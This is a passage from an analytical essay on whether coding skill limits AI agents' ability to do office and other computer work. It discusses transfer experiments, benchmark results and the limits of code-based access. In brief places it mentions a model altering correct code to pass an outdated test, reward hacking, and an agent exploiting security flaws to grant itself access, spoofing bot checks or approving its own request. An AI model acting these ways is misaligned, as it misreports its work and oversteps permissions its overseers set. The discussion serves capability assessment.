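| Agent A with better knowledge | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.570 |
| Agent A with perfect access | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.475 |
| Agent B | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.243 |
| Agent B with doubled coding | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.486 |
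| Agent B with perfect knowledge | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.270 |

Perfect coding would raise agent A's success by only 2 percentage points, while raising its knowledge to 0.75 would add 19. For agent B, doubling coding skill would double success, but perfect knowledge would add less than 3 points. The implementation claim is true of both agents, but the limiting factor is domain knowledge for A and coding skill for B.

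This is because a small increase in one input is multiplied by the other two. Each extra 0.01 of coding adds 0.004 to A's success (0.01 × 0.50 × 0.80), and each extra 0.01 of knowledge adds 0.0076 (0.01 × 0.95 × 0.80). Raising the lowest input by a fixed amount always helps most. A 5% rise in any input raises success by 5%, but A's coding can rise by only about 5% before it is perfect, whereas its knowledge could double. A developer might still sensibly start with the coding if perfecting it took a week and improving A's knowledge took two years, even though coding isn't the limiting factor.

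On some tasks, the weakest input alone might set the level of success, instead of all the inputs multiplying together. Agent A would then succeed half the time, because its knowledge is 0.50, and perfect coding would make no difference. Raising its knowledge to 0.75 would raise success to 0.75, but beyond 0.80 access would become the limit. Agent B's success would rise from 0.30 to 0.60 if its coding skill doubled, and would stop rising once coding reached 0.90. The limiting factors are the same as when the inputs multiply, but improving any other input would now have no effect. Under this rule, coding skill could determine an agent's success for years and then suddenly stop affecting it.

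Both versions assume that improving one input does not change the others, which favours the critics. But an agent that codes well might write scripts to search the firm's records for rules it doesn't know. If perfect coding also raised agent A's knowledge from 0.50 to 0.70, its success would reach 0.56, almost as high as when its knowledge alone improved to 0.75. A supporter of the skill claim could argue from this, but would need measurements of how much agents learn that way.

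### Code as a level that agents can use

The best reply to these objections is that an agent can manipulate code directly, which isn't true of neurons or transistors. Everything a chess player does at the board depends on neurons, but no player can choose a move by deciding which neurons to fire, so knowing that "chess is all neurons" doesn't help the player. An agent with a terminal can write and run code, but it can't rearrange the transistors in a processor. This is also a good reason to stop the argument at code rather than extend it to physics.

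The comparison with Anderson's physicists also becomes weaker. They had no routine way to get from the basic laws to an explanation of superconductivity, but computers have levels because engineers can routinely build one level out of another. Newell calls this a technology, meaning that once someone has specified a system at a given level, engineers can construct it by routine means, within limits of time and cost. For example, programmers write Python every day and other software turns it into machine instructions.

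This partly supports the reachability claim. Because agents can work with code directly, they can do some tasks that no button or ready-made operation covers. But being able to write code on one computer doesn't let an agent run it on the bank's.

It doesn't establish the skill claim, because the agent still has to know which program to write. Newell's routine construction begins with a specification, and he describes knowledge as the specification for what a system of symbols should be able to do. For a payroll, that includes the overtime rule, the tax rates and the payment deadline. Perlis wrote, "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." "Pay everyone for March" is an informal request, and a script is formal. Somebody has to decide what counts as overtime and how much to pay a person who left on the 12th, and the rules of Python don't settle either question. Fodor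 imagined that brains were on the outside of the head, where psychologists could examine them, and concluded that "we wouldn't know what to look for". Similarly, an agent with full control of a payroll database could change every figure but might not know which ones to change.

Working out what a client needs is a large part of a programmer's job, and many programmers are good at it, so a supporter might count it as coding skill. But if coding skill includes knowing the payroll rules, the skill claim becomes true by definition again. If it doesn't, a script can be coded without error and still pay overtime at the ordinary rate because its author believed that was the rule.

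A more promising argument for the supporter is that an agent can use code to find out what it doesn't know. It could analyse three years of payslips and work out that people earn one and a half times the normal rate after 40 hours. This would work well for rules that show up in old records. But if tax rates change in April, the payslips up to March won't contain the new rates, and an agent that doesn't know about the change has no reason to write a script to look for them.

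## The case that coding and other computer work share one underlying ability

The payroll formula treated coding, domain knowledge and access as separate inputs, but coding and other computer work may both depend on an ability the formula leaves out. Fixing a fault in a program and planning a student's timetable may each take dozens of steps. In both tasks, an agent has to choose the right next goal, keep track of the facts and constraints it has found, and check its results. On this view, coding scores and digital capability rise together because models are getting better at carrying out long tasks, and coding skill is a sign of that ability rather than its source. If so, teaching an agent more about programming languages would do little to improve its office work, but its coding score could still help predict how well it does that work.

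### Scores that rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch AI studied this pattern using principal component analysis, which finds the few dimensions that account for most of the differences in a table of scores. Models that ranked high on the main dimension tended to do better whatever the subject. Models that ranked high on the second were good at agent tasks but weaker at maths and at interpreting images, which was typical of Anthropic's Claude models.

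METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, compared models' time horizons across different kinds of work in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of around an hour or more on many coding and reasoning benchmarks, but only about two minutes on OSWorld and WebArena, which test work on a screen and in a browser. But horizons were growing at similar rates on most benchmarks.

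The similar growth fits the shared-ability view, but the gap in level needs another explanation, such as trouble reading the screen or poor tools for controlling it. Those horizons are long out of date, and computer use has improved quickly since, as GPT-5.3-Codex's large gain on OSWorld showed. But that model did no better than its predecessor on GDPval's knowledge-work tasks. This is a problem for both the shared-ability view and the skill claim, since a better shared ability should have raised that score too.

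Correlations between benchmarks can't settle which view is right, because both predict them. Imagine that coding and office scores across many models have equal variance (a measure of spread) and a correlation of 0.8, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall exactly together. Either of these rules could produce that result:

- **Shared ability.** Coding score = *g* + *c*, and office score = *g* + *o*. Here *g* is the shared ability, while *c* and *o* are unrelated influences on each kind of work. If *g* has a variance of 4 and the other two have a variance of 1 each, both scores have a variance of 5 and the correlation is 4/5, or 0.8.
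- **Skill claim.** Office score = 0.8 × coding score + *e*, where *e* is everything else that matters. If the coding score has a variance of 5 and *e* has a variance of 1.8, the office score also has a variance of 5 (0.64 × 5 + 1.8), and the correlation is again 0.8.

The two rules differ in what happens when someone changes a model's coding skill, so adding more models to the table would not help to tell them apart. If a developer adds ten points to the coding score by teaching the model something useful only for code, the office score stays the same under the first rule and rises by eight points under the second. A third possibility is that the two kinds of work have no ability in common, and the scores rise together because developers tend to train each new model on more code and more office work.

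Experiments that train a model on one kind of task and test it on another are more informative. Researchers call it transfer when training on the first kind improves performance on the second.

### Office training and coding scores

*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this sort. The researchers work at Surge AI, which sells training data for AI models. They trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model that anyone can download, on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, web research, calendars and files. None of the tasks was software engineering. A successful attempt at a task typically took 30 to 40 turns of tool calls.

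The model first learned to imitate 3,000 high-scoring attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which it made eight attempts at a task. A program scored each attempt by checking the final files and records against a list of criteria, and training made the better-scoring attempts more likely.

A companion paper on the same training run, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, adds two more benchmarks. Together, the papers report these scores:

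| Benchmark | What it tests | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out office tasks | 40 tasks like those in training | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks across many tools | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench | Helping simulated customers | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL-V4 | Calling functions correctly | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Resolving issues in real software | 20.5% | 26.3% |
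| Terminal-Bench 2 | Difficult work in a terminal | 44.9% | 47.7% |

After training on office tasks, the model solved about 42 more of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The office tasks contained nothing about the software projects in that benchmark, so the researchers compared the model's attempts from before and after training. They report that it got better at choosing the right immediate goal, building an accurate picture of the situation, keeping track of the original requirements, and checking the result.

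The third of these appears in a task that involved scheduling a student's courses, which all had to be second-year courses. The original model wrote down the rule and correctly identified STAT1010 as breaking it. Later, while fixing an overloaded semester, it chose STAT1010 as an elective and wrote that every course satisfied the rule. The trained model chose ENG2010 and moved another course to fix the overload.

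The original model made a similar mistake on a SWE-Bench Pro task that required a parser, a program that reads structured text, to preserve characters such as line endings. It wrote correct code, but then found an old test that expected a line ending to be removed, and changed the code to pass the test. The trained model treated the test as outdated and kept the line endings. Both of the original model's mistakes came from neglecting a known requirement while fixing something else, and more programming knowledge would not have prevented the scheduling one.

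After training, the share of attempts that included a formal test of the software rose from 37.5% to 73.3% across all the SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The share of retrieved text that the model had already seen fell from 22.5% to 14.3%. Its changes added an average of 112 lines, down from 416, although a shorter change isn't always better.

Training that excludes software engineering can still include coding, however. The companion paper lists terminal and bash work among the 27 categories of training task, and writing and fixing scripts counts as coding skill in the sense used here. The model may therefore have practised some coding. If that were the main cause of the gains, the largest should have been on Terminal-Bench 2, but that gain was the smallest of the six.

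The reward also complicates the result, because an attempt that met fewer than half the criteria could still earn up to 0.40 out of 1 for calling tools, using several different ones and finishing normally. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model giving up less often. Mehta and colleagues point out that the score on office tasks rose from zero to 16.5% in one set of Toolathlon results, which is consistent with that explanation. Toolathlon also shares some tools with the training tasks. And because the experiment didn't separate the effects of the two training stages, imitating Kimi K2.6 might account for much of the gain.

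Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that they trained one model once and did not train a matching copy on an equal amount of software engineering. They also picked their examples from tasks the model newly passed, to illustrate the improvement rather than measure how common each change was. Their employer has a commercial interest in showing that the training tasks produce broad improvements. The results are still good evidence that a coding score can rise without training on software engineering. But they don't show what would happen to office work if only coding skill improved, which is what the skill claim is about.

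### Coding training and coding scores

In a later Surge AI paper, *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.7 Code on coding tasks. Of these, 1,000 required changes to real software projects and 700 required producing something in a terminal. An attempt's score was the fraction of the requested checks it passed, or zero if it broke any test of a project's existing behaviour.

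The model improved on all six benchmarks tested. Its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, which asks for new software features, and from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On two harder versions of Terminal-Bench, it rose from 1.4% to 12.1% and from 0% to 7.6%. On SWE-Marathon, where an agent may work for hours on a complete system, the model completed five of 20 tasks, up from one. Some of these gains are uncertain on their own, but the pooled improvement is statistically clear.

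Many of the original model's failed attempts were nearly correct. In its failed attempts at DeepSWE, it passed a median of 86% of the tests for the requested feature. On one task with 20 requirements, it built nearly all of the feature but didn't put two functions where the task specified, so it failed 16 of 137 tests. After training, it put them in the right place and passed every test. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen conclude that the model learned "a way of finishing work" rather than new domain knowledge.

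If that is right, the same training should make the model better at scheduling courses or ordering laptops. But all six benchmarks consist of coding or terminal work. In their two experiments, the researchers tested the effect of office training on both office work and coding, but tested the effect of coding training only on coding. A test of whether coding training improves office work would bear most directly on the skill claim. The experiments also used different models and different amounts of training, so we can't compare the sizes of their gains.

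Success on a coding benchmark can depend on much more than writing code. In *HYBRID-GYM*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 4,470 examples of work in large software projects. In about 88% of them, the agent only had to find the relevant code and leave a comment there, for instance describing a plan to fix a fault at its likely cause. In the rest, it wrote a single missing function. None of the training tasks asked for a complete fix, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of such fixes, rose by 25.4 percentage points.

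Office work also requires finding the right place in a large body of material, which supports the shared-ability view. However, the model still had to read and understand code, and it was imitating other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. Skills may not carry over even within coding. The paper cites another team's finding that agents trained to fix bugs do not reliably get better at writing tests or building software libraries.

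### Coding training and other work

A few teams have tested models on other work after training them on code or terminal tasks. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SkyRL-Agent*, trained Qwen3-32B to fix software faults, using reinforcement learning alone. Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ReTerm*, trained the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B to recover from its own failed attempts at terminal tasks. Their results were:

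| Study | Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | SWE-Bench Verified (software faults) | 24.4% | 39.4% |
| | WebArena (tasks on websites) | 15.8% | 17.0% |
| | BrowseComp-Plus (research questions) | 18.1% | 19.4% |
| Xie, Feng and colleagues | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (terminal tasks) | 20.2% | 34.8% |
| | Aider Polyglot (coding problems) | 17.3% | 20.4% |
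| | SpreadsheetBench Verified (spreadsheets) | 37.8% | 48.8% |
| | AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 73.3% | 93.3% |

In the SkyRL-Agent experiment, a 15-point gain on software faults came with gains of little more than one point on website tasks and research questions, or about ten extra tasks on each. This result only weakly supports the skill claim, at least for those kinds of work. A coding score also becomes a less reliable guide to other work when developers train for it directly. An assessor who saw only the new SWE-Bench Verified score might have expected a much better browser agent.

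The ReTerm results are more encouraging for transfer. The gain was far larger in maths and spreadsheets than on Aider Polyglot, which tests coding in six languages. If the training had mainly improved coding skill, we might expect the opposite. A shared ability, such as noticing and correcting mistakes, fits this pattern better. However, the 20-point maths gain on AIME 2025 is only six problems out of 30. The model also learned from about 6,000 demonstrations by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and may have picked up more general habits of reasoning from them. Better coding could also have contributed to the spreadsheet gain, because the model acted through a terminal and presumably edited the spreadsheets with scripts.

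*DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports no such transfer to general tool use. Reinforcement learning on code and search alone did not improve results on three tool-use benchmarks, Tau2Bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, but reinforcement learning on many other kinds of artificial tasks improved all three substantially. One of these tasks was to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant, where the price of the second night's hotel set the budget for that day's meals. The artificial tasks, much like the benchmarks, required the model to call a fixed set of tools, so part of the gain may have come from practising that way of working. Even so, a large amount of training on code and search did not teach the model what those benchmarks required.

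Training on other kinds of tasks can also improve coding. *Agent Data Protocol* (2025) compares models trained only on software tasks with models trained on a mixture of tasks from several fields. On SWE-Bench, Qwen-3-8B scored 16.6% when trained on the mixture and 11.0% when trained on one collection of software tasks. The corresponding scores for Qwen-2.5-7B were 10.4% and 1.0%. Training on a single field often made models worse at other tasks. These results fit the view that coding and other computer work share one underlying ability, although a mixture can also help by supplying more or better examples.

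### Coding as a training ground

Someone who accepts a shared ability can still think that coding matters most, because coding may be the best way to train that ability. Running in winter can make a cyclist fitter for cycling, even though running technique doesn't limit how well they cycle. Similarly, training on code could improve an agent's office work even if coding skill doesn't limit that work.

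The main reason to expect this is that computers can check code automatically. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and for code, running the tests can provide it. *Coding Agents Are Outliers*, an essay on Vivek Haldar's blog, contrasts coding with marketing, where customers may take months to respond, and legal advice, whose quality may not become clear for years.

Automatic tests are also harder to cheat. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained a model in eight stages. The team put reinforcement learning on reasoning and coding before the other kinds because its rewards were the least open to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the developer wanted. The last stage relied on a judge's preferences between open-ended answers.

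Many small tests also help. The method that Mehta, Ritchie and Chen used compares eight attempts at the same task, and the model learns nothing from them if all eight get the same score. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the score is pass or fail, this happens 43% of the time (0.9⁸ + 0.1⁸). At a 5% chance of success it happens 66% of the time, so the model learns least from the hardest tasks. With 137 tests, an attempt that passes 121 scores better than one that passes 100, even though both fail the task.

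But developers can build automatic checks for other work as well. Every office task in Ritchie and colleagues' experiment had one, and the trip from Hangzhou is hard to plan but easy to check. The evidence that coding trains a wider ability is mixed so far. One experiment showed a clear gain on spreadsheets and maths, but the others showed little or no gain on browsing and tool use. Haldar argues that, because coding has special advantages, its success may not carry over to other fields, where much of what experts know is not written down. Ivanov and colleagues conclude from business simulations that coding agents do not yet generalise to complex business work.

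Coding skill can still help with training for other work, because somebody has to write the programs that check the model's work. At DeepSeek, an AI agent gathered data for each kind of task, wrote the tools, and then wrote a solution and a program to check it, making the tasks harder as it went. The team kept 4,417 tasks in 1,827 artificial environments. A model that codes well can therefore help developers train another model to plan trips, even if the second model never writes any code.

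## Whether writing code can reach every digital task

The first difference between the views is that supporters of the coding view tend to assume the reachability claim, and their critics don't. The claim is that an agent could write a program for any digital task with the access it has. Experiments can test this one task at a time. If an agent completes a task by writing code, the claim holds for that task. If it fails, there may be no such program, or the agent may not have found it. Success rates are therefore a lower bound on the share of tasks that code can reach.

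### Three business platforms

The 90 catalogue orders described earlier come from a larger set of 729 tasks on which Bechard and colleagues compared the three kinds of agent. Of these, 330 are on ServiceNow, 192 on GitLab, where programmers store and discuss software, and 207 on ERPNext, which companies use to manage invoices, stock and staff. An agent might have to sort a list of incidents, invite a colleague to a project or create a customer record. The researchers adapted the ServiceNow and GitLab tasks from two benchmarks for agents that use a browser, so the choice of tasks shouldn't favour code. Every agent had a working login. These are the success rates across all 729 tasks:

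| Model | Computer-use agent | Tool-calling agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2% | 32.9% | 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9% | 39.2% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 73.4% | 38.8% | 73.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9% | 37.1% | 77.5% |

For three of the four models, the computer-use agent and the coding agent were about equally successful, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro did clearly better with code. The difference in cost was larger. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the coding agent cost $0.56 per task and the computer-use agent cost $3.29, mainly because the computer-use agent has to read a description of each page. Two smaller models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.6-27B, completed 25.0% and 34.8% of the tasks using the browser, compared with 46.1% and 54.5% using code.

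Two of the computer-use agent's 21 browser operations run JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, so some of its successes may have involved code. The researchers also work for ServiceNow, which sells one of the three platforms and stands to gain if agents can automate it. They acknowledge that the tasks are simple, since most take only a handful of requests to a single system.

### Why the tool-calling agent fell behind

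On ServiceNow, the tool-calling agent had 83 operations, but 210 of the 330 tasks needed something none of them could do. On ERPNext it had only seven, but they were general, such as creating a record of any type. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it completed 55.6% of the ERPNext tasks and 11.5% of the ServiceNow tasks. When Bechard and colleagues counted only the kinds of task that all three agents had the means to do, the tool-calling agent's overall success rate rose from 32.9% to 51.6%, still 21 points behind the coding agent. One reason for the remaining gap is that an operation for creating an incident might let the model fill in only a few of the fields the API accepts.

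The researchers then replaced the long list with one operation that sends any request to the platform's API. The model supplies the request type, the address and the contents. It has no terminal or files, and it can't write a loop. With this operation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.5% of the 729 tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 79.2%, each slightly more than with a terminal.

The tool-calling agent was therefore limited by its narrow range of actions, and it didn't need a terminal to overcome that limit. The coding agent used its terminal mostly to send web requests. In the ServiceNow runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 97.3% of its actions used curl, a command that sends them. Even if writing such a request counts as coding, an agent that could do nothing more advanced did as well as one that could write any program, so greater programming skill would probably have added little on these tasks.

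Results could differ on larger jobs, such as changing a field in 50 records, because a coding agent can write a loop. Bechard and colleagues point out that their tasks rarely test this.

### Failures of reach and failures of reliability

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ServiceNow, the coding agent completed 55 tasks that the computer-use agent failed, and the computer-use agent completed 51 that the coding agent failed. Always picking the right agent for the task would have given a completion rate of 89.1%, compared with 73.6% for the coding agent alone and 72.4% for the computer-use agent alone.

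Code can reach most of those 51 tasks. The 330 tasks consist of 33 types with ten versions each, and the versions differ only in details such as which records to filter. The coding agent completed at least one version of every type except impersonation, a feature that lets an administrator act as another user. So at most ten of the 51 tasks were of a type it never completed. In the remaining tasks, at least 41, it failed at an operation it had completed in another version. It completed all ten versions of only three types, so unreliability was a much bigger problem here than reach.

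With both a terminal and a browser, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 83.0% on ServiceNow, its best result, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached only 72.1%, no better than with either one alone. An agent with both might have been expected to come close to 89.1%. The terminal didn't help Sonnet much because it used the browser for 82% of its actions, even though its instructions recommended the terminal for working with data. It often took 30 to 50 steps to filter a list in the browser, which the coding agent did with a few requests.

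Bechard and colleagues also checked whether faulty commands caused the coding agent's failures. They found that commands went wrong about as often in the tasks the agent completed as in those it failed, and that it usually recovered. Failed attempts were more likely to end after very few actions, or to run past 30 as the agent repeated steps without making progress.

This analysis can miss mistakes that produce no error message. In one ERPNext task, the agent had to let staff invoice a customer who had no sales order. The setting that controls this, "so_required", must be 1 to allow such invoices, despite its name. The agent saw that it was 0 and left it alone, although one short request would have changed it. The agent completed the task when it could consult the platform's documentation.

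Documentation didn't always help. In one run, the coding agent had to order a standard laptop and followed the instructions in ServiceNow's manual to add the item to a cart and then check out. The cart lost the software options, so the order lacked them. Without the manual, the agent had found a single request that placed the whole order correctly. When the researchers let agents keep notes between tasks, the notes mostly recorded details such as which field matches which label on the screen and which approaches don't work. With notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall success rate rose from 72.7% to 76.1%.

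### Two features that code did not reach

Impersonating someone in the browser takes two clicks, one to open the user menu and one to choose the person. Averaged over the four models, the computer-use agent completed 95% of these tasks, while the coding agent completed none. The coding agent found what looked like the right address, sent a request, and got a success response, but nothing changed. ServiceNow tracks impersonation with cookies, small pieces of data that a browser stores and sends back with each request. A program could capture these cookies and send them itself, but none of the agents worked this out.

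The other case is ServiceNow's workflow editor, in which people build automatic procedures by dragging and dropping steps. Bechard and colleagues describe a task outside their benchmark, which is to create a workflow that runs every day, finds the high-priority incidents assigned to a certain employee, and emails him the details. A computer-use agent can build this on the screen, but a coding agent has no reliable way to do it because ServiceNow's public API has no request for it.

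Both features are made of code, but no agent reached either one by writing code. For impersonation, a suitable program exists, so the reachability claim holds and the agents lacked the skill or knowledge to find it. An agent that knew more about web programming might well succeed. For the workflow editor, the claim appears to fail when an agent has only a terminal and the public API, however well it codes.

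The browser also had smaller advantages. On GitLab, the computer-use agent did better at actions such as following a user, which takes one click on the page but requires a program to look up identifiers first. It also did better at questions such as how many changes a person had made on a given day. The page shows the total, while the coding agent had to work it out from the project's history. Code can reach these answers, but it takes more steps and has more chances to go wrong.

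### Desktop tasks without the mouse

Epoch AI judged that about 15% of OSWorld's tasks need only a terminal and that scripts can replace much of the clicking in another 30%. One reviewer classified every task, and another checked a random sample. The terminal tasks include forcing a frozen word processor to close. One of the tasks open to scripting is to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value of the cell above. Once the agent has found out which spreadsheet is open, it can fill in the cells with a short Python script. OSWorld's checks examine only the final state of the machine, so an agent is not marked down for using a script.

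Epoch AI's figures are judgements about what an agent could do. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026), a blog post by Bowen Wang, reports what happened when two coding agents attempted the tasks. Wang installed Codex and Claude Code on the test machines and passed them the instructions, without adding any special means of controlling the screen. The post compares their scores with those of the same models working through the screen:

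| Model | Through the screen | As a coding agent | As a coding agent, after an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 54.0% | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0% | 49.9% | 68.5% |

Even before the audit, both coding agents scored above 45%, the combined share of Epoch AI's two groups. Some of the difference may come from the about 8% of OSWorld tasks that are impossible by design, which an agent passes by saying they can't be done.

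The audit changes the comparison a lot because it raises the coding agents' scores by about 18 points. It must have either credited many attempts that the automatic checks had failed or removed tasks from the count, but the post's main text doesn't say which. An audit would certainly have faults to correct, since Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of OSWorld's tasks. The instructions for one specify hire cars from the 10th to the 11th of the month, but an agent fails unless it also sets both times to noon.

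Some failures would be harder to judge. A script can write a new formula into a spreadsheet file, but the result may not update until someone opens the file in the spreadsheet program, so auditors might disagree about whether the task was finished. Wang also gives no audited scores for the screen-based agents, which may have lost marks to the same faults. We therefore can't tell whether the true gap is closer to seven points or to 25.

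*WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gap. In its test on OSWorld, an AI judge decided whether each result met the intent of the request. A coding agent that couldn't see the screen was about as accurate as a screen-based agent using the same model, and took half as many steps. *OpenComputer* (2026) compares the two methods on 343 desktop tasks that its researchers considered suitable for both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.0% of them through the screen and 67.2% with terminal commands and scripts, but took 622 seconds per task through the screen and only 141 with scripts. These results suggest that code can reach most ordinary desktop tasks, including many that people would normally do with a mouse.

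Screen-based agents have improved since Wang's test. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 as having reached 86.0% by August 2026 without a separate way to run code. OSWorld's tasks are short. Its developers now offer a harder set of 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*.

Other tasks do depend on seeing the screen. Li and colleagues put together 114 tasks that require an agent to use both the screen and the command line, such as playing a desktop game to find a fault and then correcting the game's code. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 35.1% of them when it had both. No model passed more than 3.5% with the command line alone or 1.8% with the screen alone. But Li and colleagues chose the tasks because they need both, and the tasks require screenshots as evidence of the work. The results show that such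 tasks exist but not how common they are.

### Obstacles that better coding could remove

The claim that writing code can reach every digital task is false. It is close to true for simple tasks on systems with a broad API, when the agent already has a login. The experiments mostly concern tasks of this kind. Bechard and colleagues left out work that needs human oversight, and an agent in OSWorld has a practice machine to itself. Outside such tests, a coding agent can face four kinds of obstacle: there may be no programmatic route to the result, its account may lack permission, the system may require proof of identity, or the result may depend on another person.

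Better coding helps most when the software that lacks a code interface is on the agent's own computer, because the agent may be able to build the interface itself. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, tested agents on 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications. The command-line agents had to use a ready-made set of commands for each application and could not write scripts to change the files directly. The best of them completed 48.2% of the tasks, compared with 59.1% for the best screen-based agent. Nearly all the failures examined came from commands that were missing or didn't work as described.

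The researchers then had Codex, running GPT-5.5, repair the commands and write the missing ones. With these, the same command-line agent completed 69.3% of tasks, though its success on web tasks didn't improve. Zhou and colleagues treat this figure as an upper bound because Codex could see what the tests would check. Still, much of what had looked like a limit of the command line was due to broken or missing commands that a coding agent could fix or write.

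An agent can't add a new API to software on another company's server. It may be able to find an undocumented route, as with impersonation, which depends partly on coding skill. If no such route exists, a supporter of the reachability claim could still reply that a program can move the mouse and press keys. An agent with a browser could therefore write a script that builds the workflow by dragging the steps into place. Code could then reach almost anything a person can click.

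The reply works, but it gives little support to the claim that coding skill limits what an agent can do. If the agent knows the page's layout in advance, it can write the whole script at once, and its coding skill matters. If it has to look at the screen before choosing each click, each line of the script only names a button, and the hard part is reading the screen. Some of Li and colleagues' tasks are like this, since matching a colour by eye requires looking at the latest image before each adjustment.

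Lack of permission is a different problem. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the tool-calling agent in Bechard and colleagues' study had no operation that would fetch the data it needed. It used another operation to create a small program on ServiceNow's server, and the program fetched the data. This worked only because the agent's account already had permission to run such programs. If an account isn't allowed to place orders, a better-written request will still be refused. The researchers therefore see the account's permissions, rather than the list of allowed commands, as the place to control an agent.

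Software often has security flaws, and an agent that is good at finding and exploiting them could break in and give itself access that nobody granted. Better coding might therefore overcome a lack of permission, but only if the agent goes beyond its limits. An assessor judging what an agent could do if someone misused it can't treat permission as a fixed barrier.

Some identity checks only try to tell people from programs. Li and colleagues mention tests that examine how the pointer speeds up and slows down, and reject simulated movements. A skilled programmer might be able to imitate human movement well enough to pass. Other checks ask for something that belongs to a particular person, such as a passport, a face on a live video call or a code sent to a phone. An honest agent needs that person's help, which no program can supply. Such checks also matter in tests of whether an agent could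 copy itself to other computers, because the agent may have to open an account to rent one.

Coding helps least when the result depends on another person. The ServiceNow operations in Bechard and colleagues' study include submitting a change for approval and approving it. An agent whose account allowed both could mark its own request as approved. But if the task was to get the manager's approval, the agent would not have done it, because the manager would not have considered the request. The same is true of getting a customer to reply or two colleagues to agree on a date. A program can send the message, and a well-written message may help, but the other person still has to decide.

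## What goes wrong when the agent can already write the code

Most of the obstacles in the last section lie outside the agent, such as a request missing from an API, an account without permission, or a manager who hasn't replied. Supporters and critics of the skill claim also disagree about tasks without these obstacles, where the agent has a login and some program would do the job. Supporters expect failures on these tasks to come mainly from bad code, while critics expect the code to run but do the wrong thing.

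### A coding agent runs an invented company

Ivanov and colleagues tested this in Odoo, software that companies use to manage sales, stock, manufacturing, purchasing and staff. They set up a fictional company with products, vendors, price lists, parts lists and delivery times. The agent's only tools were a terminal and a password for the database. It had basic examples of five of Odoo's data models (the formats in which Odoo stores records) but no full manual, so it had to explore the system by writing its own queries. The researchers ran the agent with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both at their highest reasoning settings.

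In one scenario, a customer with $12,000 needs 40 ergonomic chairs within 7 days, and another with $9,000 needs 30 within 10 days. The agent has to keep a gross margin of at least 25%, spend as little as possible on procurement, and leave the list price unchanged. Both budgets come to $300 a chair. At that price, a chair can cost the company at most $225.

Some invented figures show why this is hard. Suppose the company has 25 chairs in stock that cost $180 each, and it can get more in five days at $230 each or in nine days at $180 each. The agent could assign the stock to either customer with equally good code, but the results differ. If it gives the stock to the customer with the later deadline, all 40 chairs for the other customer must be five-day chairs. That order then costs $9,200, which leaves a margin of 23% and breaks the policy. If it gives the stock to the customer with the earlier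 deadline, that customer's order costs $7,950, the margin is 34%, and the company saves $1,250 overall.

After each run, a program compared the database with the correct result. It checked whether the agent had met the constraints, found the best plan, followed the policies, and linked records correctly, such as a purchase order to the sale it serves.

On ten easy scenarios, such as creating an invoice or choosing the cheapest vendor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reliably scored above 80%. To challenge it, the researchers had to raise the number of decisions and constraints to five or more. As difficulty increased across 20 scenarios, the agent first missed the cheapest plan while still meeting most or all of the constraints. On the hardest scenarios, it stopped meeting the constraints and linked fewer of its records.

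The agent's access and the system stayed the same throughout, so neither explains the decline. But a plan with more decisions also needs more code, so the decline alone doesn't show whether the planning or the programming got worse. Ivanov and colleagues add that people would also struggle with many of the harder allocation problems without a computer.

### Four kinds of failure

One of the failed tasks came with a policy to order only from American vendors. Odoo has a field for each vendor's country, but the agent's script kept vendors whose names contained "American", "Northern", "Catalyst" or one of several other words. This filter would have accepted a Canadian firm called Northern Lighting and rejected an Ohio firm called Lakeside Timber. Ivanov and colleagues call such shortcuts "lazy code heuristics".

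In another task, the agent had to scrap some LED boards with condensation damage. The boards were in the warehouse with all the others, but the agent decided that water-damaged boards must be stored in a fridge. It searched for a fridge location, which was sensible given that assumption, found nothing, and concluded that someone had already thrown the boards away.

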